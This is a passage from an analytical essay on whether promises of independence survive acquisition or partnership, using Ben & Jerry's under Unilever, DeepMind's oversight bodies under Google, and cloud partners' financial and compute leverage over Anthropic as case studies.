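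The arrangement worked at least tolerably for about two decades. The brief credits the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont plant, resisting cheaper ingredients and adopting standards that excluded genetically modified ones. The brief is one side's account, but others gave similar verdicts. The IU McKinney School of Law summarised an August 2015 article titled "How the Social Mission of Ben & Jerry's Survived Being Gobbled Up". The law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz were less positive in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2012. They thought the company had kept some of its values but most observers were disappointed, and they mentioned that Unilever had dropped the Wavy Gravy flavour in 2003 because it did not make enough money.

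The serious break with Unilever came in 2021, after Ben & Jerry's decided to end its sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever later sold the trademark rights there, and the independent directors sued in July 2022, alleging that the board had not consented. The parties settled that December. Unilever again promised to respect the board's authority and agreed to make payments to charities and Palestinian farmers.

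In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had four times stopped the brand from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza (Fortune (2024)). The board later added claims that Unilever had blocked criticism of Donald Trump and ousted a chief executive for siding with the board. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Within days, Magnum adopted eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. By late January, six of the eight remaining directors had left, three of them because of the term limit, and the other two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that this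 amounted to removing the directors, which the merger agreement forbade.

Magnum argues that the changes were proper and that the people involved were at fault. In September 2026 it alleged that the former chair, Anuradha Mittal, had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). She has sued both companies for defamation.

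On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He based the ruling mostly on who was entitled to sue. He held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026)). He conceded that the clauses giving the board authority "are in tension with" those limiting the directors' power to sue (Inklebarger's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026)). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missed payments.

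This surprised people who thought they knew the deal's terms. Page and Katz, relying on the company's securities filings, had written that the board could sue Unilever for breaches, at Unilever's expense. Twenty-six years passed before a court ruled on the limits of that right, and by then the directors who wanted to use it had lost their seats.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and signalled it would replace its charitable foundation. A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly. The old foundation has lost its funding and plans to suspend operations on December 31, 2026, unless it wins in court (Vermont Business Magazine,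 *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026).

So far the fight has cost the owner little in sales. Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, reported that the brand's revenue was above $1 billion and had grown 9% for the year to date. Fear of losing customers could give an owner a reason to keep its promises, but Ben & Jerry's customers mostly kept buying.

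### The cases side by side

| Promise | Legal form | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: no new data collection | Blog posts, and statements to regulators | 2014 to August 2016 | Facebook linked the accounts |
| WhatsApp: no ads | Public statements, and a stock clause for the founders | 2014 to June 2025 | Meta wanted revenue from the app |
| Instagram: independent operation | Public statements | 2012 to 2018 at most | A dispute over resources, then the founders' resignation |
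| GitHub: independent operation | Public statements | 2018 to August 2025 | Microsoft left the chief executive's post empty and moved GitHub into its AI group |
| Fitbit: no European health data for Google's ads | Binding commitments to the European Commission | Since 2020, due to run for ten years | Still in force |
| Ben & Jerry's: board authority over the social mission | Merger contract, and a 2022 settlement | 2000 to 2021 without open conflict | Political disputes, then new rules that disqualified the directors |

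The table probably makes promises look more fragile than they are, because it lists famous cases and most of them became famous for going wrong. When a buyer leaves a subsidiary alone for twenty years, there are no lawsuits or resignation letters for the press to cover. Suppose buyers make 100 promises and break 20. If the press covers 90% of the broken promises and 10% of the kept ones, the public sees 18 broken promises and 8 kept ones, so buyers appear to break about 70% of their promises instead of 20%.

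Researchers could correct for this by following acquisitions chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Management scholars have done so with large samples of technology acquisitions, but mostly to learn whether absorbing a company helps or harms its output of patents and products. Kept promises are harder to count, since many promises exist only in interviews and blog posts and few are precise enough to score. The cases here can suggest how a promise fails, but they are not enough to estimate how often that happens.

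The number of successes also depends on when you count. In 2015, both WhatsApp and Ben & Jerry's would have qualified. Some promises also last because the buyer gives up nothing by keeping them. Unilever had to keep Ben & Jerry's in Vermont for only five years, and the company is still there after 26. Unilever also had to fund charitable contributions for at least ten years, and by the plaintiffs' count the foundation received more than $68 million over 24. After the first ten years, the contract let Unilever stop paying if the foundation's activities and performance were no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". The payments continued for about another fourteen years and stopped during the lawsuit.

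Selection bias also makes written contracts look less effective than they are. Sellers who expect trouble ask for stronger terms, so detailed promises tend to cover the relationships most likely to go bad. Ben & Jerry's, for example, strained its owner more than most subsidiaries do because it wanted to take public positions on wars and presidents.

### What makes a promise last

Page and Katz concluded that the surest way to protect a company's mission is to put committed people in charge of it, and promises did tend to fail around the time founders left. But a founder's departure is often a symptom of a failing promise. WhatsApp's data promise failed while both founders were still there, and Systrom left Instagram because of the treatment he was complaining about. When founders' stock vests over four years, outsiders also cannot tell during that time whether they are staying because the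 promise is holding or because of the money. The independent board at Ben & Jerry's did better than any founder because it renewed its own membership and outlasted Cohen's formal role, but the parent company eventually found a way to disqualify its members.

Separate revenue predicted less than one might expect about whether independence promises would last. WhatsApp gave up its fee months before the data change, which fits the idea that a unit without income is easier to overrule. But Ben & Jerry's had over $1 billion in revenue and still lost its board. A subsidiary's revenue belongs to its parent, so it makes the subsidiary worth keeping but doesn't give it money of its own to resist with. Success can even make a promise end sooner. Instagram's growth made it a threat, according to Systrom, and GitHub's usefulness for AI led Microsoft to control it more closely.

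Written terms helped when they were specific. They gave Ben & Jerry's directors enough leverage to reach a settlement in 2022 and left them some legal claims in 2026, whereas the founders of Instagram and GitHub are not known to have had any terms they could enforce in court. But Ben & Jerry's contract did not stop its parent company from acting first and litigating later, and a subsidiary's directors can lose their seats in days while a lawsuit takes years.

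An outside enforcer looks like the most promising safeguard, though the evidence is thin. The Commission does not depend on Google for its seat, budget or right to bring a case, whereas the directors of Ben & Jerry's depended on their parent company for two of those three. An enforcer needs a promise it can check, such as one to keep health data out of an advertising system. It also needs a penalty large enough to matter, which the WhatsApp fine probably was not.

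Ownership and partnership differ more in who may sue than in how any promise is worded. The directors of Ben & Jerry's lost most of their case because they could not speak for the company in court. A partnered lab would not lose on that ground, because it is itself a party to its contract and its own board decides whether to sue. It might still hesitate to sue a partner that is its main chip supplier, but that partner could not end the dispute by disqualifying the lab's directors.

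## DeepMind's oversight bodies under Google

DeepMind's founders wanted a contract roughly like Ben & Jerry's, which gave a board authority over one subject while the buyer owned everything else. Their contract is still private, so outsiders have had to reconstruct its terms from interviews, many of them with people who worked at DeepMind or invested in it.

### The 2014 terms

The fullest account is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article that drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources. According to Hodson, Hassabis did not need to sell because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. He spent much of 2013 negotiating a deal that would let the lab use Google's money and computing power while operating as a separate entity.

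Before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. If DeepMind created artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a panel called the Ethics Board would control the core technology. One source told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another said that all three founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the companies kept the board's membership secret.

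As Hodson described the agreement, the board's control began with AGI. The public does not know how the contract defined AGI or who would decide that DeepMind had built it. Google kept an owner's ordinary rights over everything short of AGI, which left a large gap, because a model could be dangerous or profitable enough to cause a dispute long before anyone agreed to call it AGI.

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes what seems to be a different body, a safety council that included Musk and met only once, at the offices of his rocket company, SpaceX. Google's co-founder Larry Page and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, and Musk came away thinking the council was worthless. Google may have set up two bodies, or people may remember the same one differently. Neither account mentions a decision that either body made against Google's wishes.

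The founders also got Google to agree to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work, as Hassabis said publicly after the sale. Such a promise should suit a contract well, because it is short and easy to check. But without the text of the agreement, outsiders cannot tell who could enforce the promise or whether it covered technology that DeepMind and Google built together.

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge was much broader than DeepMind's ban because it covered the whole company, but it was unilateral, so Google could withdraw it without anyone's consent. Nolan reported that Google did so in February 2025. In April 2026, Google accepted the Pentagon's terms for using Gemini on classified networks. Gemini is the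 main product of DeepMind, which sold itself to Google in 2014 on condition that the military would not get its technology. Nobody is known to have gone to court over that promise.

### Two panels of outsiders

DeepMind set up its own outside panel when it moved into health care in February 2016. Suleyman led the new division, DeepMind Health, which built an app called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work needed confidential patient records, so he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent figures from British health care and technology. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired it.

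The panel could inspect the division's work, commission audits and publish what it found, but it could not stop a project. Its members were right to be careful, because the British information commissioner found that one of the partner hospitals had broken the law in handling patient data. But Suleyman had agreements with four large hospitals by the end of 2017. In its 2018 report, the panel asked how well DeepMind Health could resist if its parent told it to break a promise.

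Google announced a health division, Google Health, on November 8, 2018, and five days later DeepMind said that the Streams team would join it. The panel overseeing the team's work had no say in the move and closed as the transfer went ahead in 2019. Google had moved the work to a part of the company where the panel had no role, although no one had overruled any of the panel's findings. Hodson thought that Google had otherwise not interfered much with DeepMind, but treated the episode as the first real cause for concern about the lab's independence.

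Google's own attempt to bring in outsiders lasted just over a week. In late March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight people from universities, business and public life who would advise on difficult uses of AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

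The council would have had no power to block anything, and it belonged to Google as a whole, so closing it took no authority away from DeepMind. The closure is still useful evidence on the removal test. It followed a staff revolt over who should sit on the council and had little to do with commercial pressure. When a body exists at its owner's discretion, the owner can close it for any reason, including one that many safety-minded employees support.

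### The attempt to leave

The founders were meanwhile trying to replace the 2014 terms with something stronger. Talks on a new structure began around 2015, when Google reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet, and ended in April 2021. Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported the outcome the next month. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists some of the options from Olson's report, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. People familiar with the plans told Olson that the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were developing. Olson's later book, *Supremacy* (2024), describes their proposed "global interest company", which would have an oversight board that included outsiders.

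In English law, the usual non-profit form is a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders and normally pays no dividends. If Google had agreed to such a structure, it would have had no shares to vote, and DeepMind's board would have made the decisions that its contracts with Google left open. Google would probably have remained a funder and customer, which would have made DeepMind a partnered lab.

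Hoffman pledged $1 billion towards DeepMind's independence, a large sum for one investor, but it would have covered only about a year and a half of the lab's losses at the 2019 rate. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million, about $660 million, in 2019. Some of its income also came from Alphabet companies, which paid it £54 million for services in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff alone. An independent DeepMind would have needed other investors quickly, as well as a supplier of computing power, and Google was the obvious candidate for both. The pledge may have been more useful for bargaining than for funding the lab.

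Google refused because it thought non-profit status made no sense after all the money it had put into the lab, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's report on Olson's story. This is hard to fault as a commercial argument, since the founders had sold the right to direct the lab and were asking for it back while Google kept funding the lab.

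DeepMind's bargaining position had also weakened during the talks. In 2019 Hodson listed three sources of leverage: many employees felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, the lab's scientific feats brought its parent good publicity, and Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, sympathised with the lab. Page stepped down in December 2019 and Pichai took over. The same month Suleyman announced that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google, so one of the three founders said to sit on the Ethics Board no longer worked at the lab. A source close to the company also told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hassabis's share was probably worth around £100 million. The founders were negotiating with a company that controlled their payout, though Hodson doubted that money would sway Hassabis much.

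DeepMind described the talks more mildly than Sebastian Mallaby did. A spokesperson told The Verge that DeepMind had explored different structures "within the Alphabet group" and that it kept "operational autonomy". Mallaby's account, as summarised by Axios, describes an attempt to leave Google altogether. Both could be accurate for different stages of six years of talks, but they imply different things about how much the founders thought they could achieve as a subsidiary.

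### Review by insiders

When the talks ended, Google gave oversight of DeepMind's future work to the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly its highest review board. Olson described its members as mostly senior Google executives, although the founders had asked for a board that included outsiders. The Verge noted that her report did not mention what had become of the 2014 Ethics Board.

A council of executives has some advantages over a panel of outsiders. Its members know the products, see plans early and are senior enough to stop a launch, whereas the health panel could only publish a complaint afterwards. But they work for the company whose interests they may have to oppose, and Google's chief executive can change the membership or overrule them. Such a council can catch mistakes that Google would want to avoid anyway, but it is much less likely to hold out for a safety measure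 that Google has rejected.

By 2024 DeepMind also had an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, which its chief operating officer and its head of responsibility co-chaired, and an AGI Safety Council under Legg, which dealt with extreme risks. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed projects against Google's AI Principles, so when Google removed the weapons pledge from those principles in 2025, it changed the standard that DeepMind's own reviewers applied without having to change the council or its members. A responsibility team did much of the supporting work, and in August 2026 Google was planning to move that team out of DeepMind.

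### The merger with Google Brain

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" because it feared for the search business. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

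Hassabis became head of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. In a memo to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023), he called for greater speed and simpler decision-making. He promised to build advanced AI "safely and responsibly", but the only new body he announced was a Scientific Board to oversee research progress and direction. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-time DeepMind research leader, was to run it. He and four other managers of the new unit, Hassabis, Legg, Jeff Dean and Zoubin Ghahramani, would choose its members.

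The merger probably also made the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement harder to apply, if it was still in force. The agreement concerned DeepMind's core technology, but both groups developed Gemini, the merged lab's main line of models, and Google's side invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. If a later Gemini model counted as AGI, Google could argue that much of its technology had never been DeepMind's.

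The merger gave Hassabis more power but reportedly also frustrated him. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* reported insiders' claims that he disliked the new focus on commercial products and had considered leaving Google before the merger. He also reportedly reorganised parts of the lab to give pure research more room. Researchers stayed on two continents, which slowed decisions and annoyed people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

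### August 2026

Google responded to that problem by gathering its AI leadership in California. Control had been moving there for some time before the announcement of August 5, 2026. Kavukcuoglu gradually took over oversight of Gemini, became Google's chief AI architect in the summer of 2025, and moved to Mountain View in 2026. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had returned from retirement to work on AI, said in June that he liked to "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team. An engineer told Nolan that reporting lines had been shifting away from Hassabis for a while, and another could not remember seeing him walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was present and often in the London office.

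The August change made this official. Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab and reports to Pichai, without the chief executive title Hassabis had held. Besides becoming chairman, Hassabis was named chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, as Axios noted.

Hassabis's post as chairman probably carries less power than the title can suggest. The chairman of an independent company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but Hassabis chairs a unit whose head, Kavukcuoglu, answers to Pichai, and nothing in that reporting line lets Hassabis overrule or replace him. Some staff wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave altogether. One engineer called the reshuffle a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and Fortune (2026) reported that several employees feared for the firewall that had long separated the lab from its parent.

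Google disputes this. Its spokesperson promised separate leadership and research autonomy, and said that London remained central and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay there. The reply has some merit. Kavukcuoglu founded DeepMind's deep learning team and is hardly an outsider brought in to control the lab. Hassabis had also held his job at Google's discretion, so the legal position did not change.

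The lab lost a leader whom Google would have found hard to overrule. Hassabis is a founder and a Nobel laureate with a following among the staff, and a public break with him would have embarrassed Google badly. Kavukcuoglu has kept a much lower profile, and he starts under pressure to show quick results. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Google held formal authority throughout, and DeepMind lost some of its real authority when Hassabis stopped leading it.

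The autonomy that Google promised is also narrow, because freedom to choose research topics does not include the right to delay a product or refuse a customer. In 2021 DeepMind's spokesperson had claimed operational autonomy, which sounds broader, but two phrases from press officers five years apart are weak evidence.

In his message about the change, Hassabis said that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted to focus on its broader development (*Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026)). If he is right about the timing, the event the Ethics Board was created for is approaching, and the founder who negotiated the board has just given up running the lab. It is not publicly known whether the 2014 agreement still binds Google. The new DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis and Legg introduced with the Google executive James Manyika, publishes essays on subjects such as economic policy for AGI and monitoring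 AI systems' reasoning. It gives the two founders a public voice but no part in Google's decisions.

In May 2026 a group of staff in London began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan called the first formal attempt to unionise at a frontier lab. The immediate cause was the dispute over military work, but the campaign also grew out of anger at the withdrawal of the weapons pledge. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

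A recognised union would be harder for Google to remove than any earlier body, because British law lets a public committee order an employer to recognise a union that has enough support among the workers. Compulsory recognition covers only bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so Google would have to agree before a union could negotiate about weapons or the release of models. A union can still organise a strike or embarrass an employer over matters outside its formal remit.

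### Money and influence from the inside

One argument for staying inside Google is financial. At Davos in January 2026, an Axios reporter asked Hassabis whether he felt pressure to raise revenue through things like advertising, and he said the lab felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI was testing advertisements at the time and projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year. Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion on capital investment in 2026. At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would last less than two days, which gives some idea of how much DeepMind would have had to raise elsewhere if Google had let it leave.

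Google's money also brings pressure. It let DeepMind operate for years without covering its costs, as the patient-owner argument predicts, and by Hodson's account Google mostly left the lab alone while it lost hundreds of millions of pounds. But Google then cited its spending as the reason to refuse the lab independence, and it has not shown the same patience with Gemini. The Straits Times described the $205 billion as a reason why Kavukcuoglu must deliver quickly, and one engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up with rivals. Hassabis's remark at Davos was about advertising, so it is not evidence that DeepMind can take its time releasing models.

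Being part of Google has given DeepMind's leaders influence over Google's own AI. Google would have built powerful AI with or without DeepMind, since it already had Google Brain. A separate DeepMind could have criticised Google's models or set an example for them, but it could not have run them. By staying, Hassabis led Google's main AI effort for more than three years. A DeepMind veteran now has that job, and Hassabis holds the top scientific post at Alphabet. No founder of a partnered lab has had comparable authority over a partner's own models. If DeepMind's leaders care more about safety than the managers Google would otherwise have chosen, their presence might reduce the risk from Google's AI more than an independent lab could.

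The public record offers little support for this argument on safety. The known examples of Hassabis getting his way concern research, such as reportedly making room for pure science after the merger. DeepMind's position was clearest on military use, and Google ended up taking the opposite one. After Google signed the Pentagon deal, more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider it.

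That record is probably biased against the insiders, though, because outsiders hear mainly about the arguments that the lab lost. When a DeepMind manager persuades a Google executive to add a safeguard, nobody writes an open letter about it. People who think influence from inside works could reasonably say that most of it would be invisible. But outsiders would also see little if that influence didn't exist, and nobody outside Google can check which is true.

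Influence also lasts only while the parent needs the people who have it. Hodson thought in 2019 that Google would tolerate a lot from DeepMind to keep its researchers from joining rivals. In one week of June 2026, the Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to aggressive recruiting, frustration at trailing in the race, and the hope of getting rich from shares in labs about to go public. Few of those who left seem to have done so because DeepMind was losing its independence. If so, Google lost little by reducing that independence, and the risk of losing staff did not deter it in the way Hodson had described.

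## What a partner can do without voting control

Google could accept the Pentagon's terms for Gemini, and plan to move DeepMind's responsibility team, without anyone's permission. Amazon, Google and Microsoft cannot make such decisions at Anthropic, where they hold only non-voting shares, and Microsoft cannot make them at OpenAI. A partner can influence a lab only through contracts, money, chips, customers and regular contact with its managers.

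The FTC staff's January 2025 report is the main evidence on how this contact worked, because the staff could read the companies' internal documents. They blacked out or anonymised much of what they found to protect trade secrets. A typical finding concerns "at least one partnership", which could mean Microsoft's with OpenAI or either of Anthropic's. The evidence ends in September 2024. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson voted to publish the report, and his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025) called its insights from company documents valuable. But he told readers to skip the part on possible future effects, because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions.

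### Advice, notice and access

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Another passage describes a right to give input, but the staff redacted what the input concerned. Advance notice could affect safety because a partner that hears about a planned delay two weeks early can object while the lab's managers can still change their minds, without outsiders knowing. But a right to be heard gives the partner little influence unless it has some other leverage over the lab.

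The staff noted that companies differed in how far they used these rights, and the public version of the report describes no case in which a partner changed a safety decision. This is some evidence that partners did not do so, because the FTC had asked how the partnerships affected decisions about new product releases. The evidence is weaker because the staff removed material from the public version.

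Microsoft could attend OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer until July 2024, when it gave up the seat under antitrust scrutiny. Reid Hoffman, who had pledged $1 billion towards DeepMind's independence, also sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until 2023. Regulators probably make partners more careful about such arrangements, because officials may treat a deal as a merger if the partner openly directs the lab. Britain's competition authority opened inquiries into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic in 2024, but closed both.

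Some contracts affected the timing of releases. In at least one partnership, the lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, and could not launch a new model itself before launching it there. One cloud company described simultaneous availability as its "core ask". Such a clause could hinder a cautious launch, although it still lets a lab withhold a model from everybody. A lab that wanted to sell a new model only through its own service for two months, so that its staff could watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly, would have to launch on the partner's cloud as well, or wait. The clause may have lapsed since 2024.

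Exclusivity gave Microsoft more power over OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider from 2019 and built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have switched providers quickly if the two fell out. OpenAI can now use any cloud, and Microsoft has lost most of that power.

Partners also learned a lot about the labs' technology and finances. Several contracts gave them access to models, training methods or source code. Companies placed engineers inside each other's teams, and one called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. This knowledge can help a partner judge what a delay would cost the lab and how seriously the lab takes its own safety objection, though it doesn't let the partner overrule a safety decision.

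A partner that has learned to build frontier models loses less by walking away, and this may be the more important effect. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Microsoft is the clearest example because it has the right to deploy OpenAI's models. Satya Nadella said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". However, Microsoft's best-known intervention at OpenAI was an offer that same month to hire the lab's staff.

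Internal documents also showed that some of the companies thought a cloud partner might one day buy its lab, while others were less receptive to the idea. Managers who hope to sell their lab might avoid annoying the likely buyer. That seems a remote concern at Anthropic now, since its founders control most shareholder votes and its shares were worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price.

### Money that depends on targets

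Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised more money on conditions, though accounts of the amount differ. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) put the further financing at up to $20 billion, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. That amount would shrink by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the public offering. Google's purchase at the offering reduced the further financing to about $10 billion.

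The targets are based on revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money tied to them. A safety delay could therefore cost the lab funding even though no clause mentions releases. Suppose a lab earns 10 a quarter, and a new model would raise that to 14, 18 and 22 in the next three quarters. Its revenue over the four quarters would be 64. If the lab held the model back for six months to test it, it would earn 10, 10, 10 and 14, or 44. With a target of 50, the delay would make the lab miss the target.

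Anthropic has told investors that it has exceeded such targets in the past, and it had drawn none of the money by the end of June 2026. Outsiders cannot work out how long a delay would make it miss them, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public exhibits. It was allowed to do so on the grounds that the figures were confidential and not material to investors.

Amazon's conditional investment in Anthropic depends on Anthropic taking up Amazon's computing capacity rather than on model sales. Zinner reported that Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic stock under an April 2026 agreement and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. A late model release need not affect these payments, but a pause in training might, because Anthropic would then need fewer chips.

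Neither sum gives the partner much leverage any more. At the end of September Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and in November Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion. Google's remaining $10 billion is less than 5% of Anthropic's cash, investments and share sale combined. Conditional money would matter much more to a smaller lab, or to Anthropic if investors lost their enthusiasm for AI.

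The agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap, so the caps protect Anthropic only while its partners choose to keep them. Amazon owned 14.6% of the shares after the offering, presumably because the cap uses a different share count. Lichtenberg noted that Amazon chose not to waive its cap for the offering and that converting all its remaining notes (loans exchangeable for shares) would raise its stake to 23.6%. Amazon would still have no vote with that stake.

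Amazon has little reason to pressure Anthropic by asking for repayment of those notes, because they are worth far more as shares. The principal was $6.2 billion, and the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offering price, the notes that Amazon still holds would convert into shares worth about $128 billion. If Amazon did want repayment, it could choose to take it out of what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, according to Zinner.

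Non-voting shares also reduce what the public learns. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus defines principal holders and related persons by their voting shares. Anthropic's biggest partners therefore fall outside the sections that would normally describe a company's dealings with powerful shareholders.

### Chips and customers

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with its three cloud partners, according to its amended prospectus of November 2 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The total was $252.5 billion in the draft that Reuters saw in September (KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The table compares these three contracts with two other large ones.

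| Supplier | Commitment | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Anthropic, if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | Anthropic, for the same kind of breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
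| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion of equipment leases (September draft) | Neither side, except after a default |

A safety delay is not one of these grounds. If Anthropic paused a model and needed less capacity for a year, it would still owe the full minimum. But the contracts give Anthropic a legal claim to computing power, which DeepMind has never had against Google. A cloud company that withheld promised chips to punish a refusal would risk the breach that lets Anthropic leave, and it would lose a very large customer.

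A lab's claim against a supplier covers only capacity that the supplier has already promised. Anthropic expects demand for AI to exceed what the supply of computing power can support, so every lab wants more chips than it has. A partner can sell the next batch to another customer, or use it for its own models, without breaching its contract. It doesn't have to give a reason, and the lab might never know whether a safety dispute played a part. Anthropic tells investors that its access to computing power could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", though no public evidence connects any such step to a safety decision.

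SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has the clearest means of threatening Anthropic. Anthropic is expected to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once it delivers all the computing capacity, and from early 2027 SpaceXAI can end the arrangement with three months' notice. Nobody has reported that SpaceXAI has threatened to do so.

The cloud providers control access to customers as well as chips. Many companies buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee. A partner could raise that fee or promote its own models instead. It could also pass on complaints when Anthropic refuses a use, because the refused customer is the partner's customer too. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic acknowledging that the clouds gain "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

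This dependence seems to have peaked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) put the marketplaces' share of revenue at 48% for the first half of 2026. The share for the first nine months was 44%, which, given Anthropic's total revenue, implies a share of about 40% in the third quarter.

### Pressure without a request

Partner pressure is direct when the partner asks the lab to change a safety decision. There is no public record of a partner using any of the levers above to press for such a change. These requests would probably be private, so a few could have happened without appearing in the public record.

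A partner can put pressure on a lab without asking for anything, because fixed bills and revenue targets make delays expensive and the lab's managers know it. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes its statement that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments. Yet about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

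Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. Over the following twelve months it owes its suppliers $69.8 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. If revenue stopped growing, it would roughly cover the computing bill and leave nothing for salaries or other expenses. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 20% a quarter, less than half the third-quarter rate, and all of that growth depended on a new model, holding the model back for six months would cost about $11 billion in sales. The loss would be smaller if existing models kept winning customers.

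The bills alone are ordinary commercial pressure on the lab, since any supplier would charge for that much computing power. The revenue targets are closer to pressure from a partner, because Google made its money conditional on them, even if it only wanted to protect its investment. When a lab is owned, its parent pays for the data centres and wants a return on them, as Google does from Gemini, so the pressure reaches the lab through the parent's instructions.

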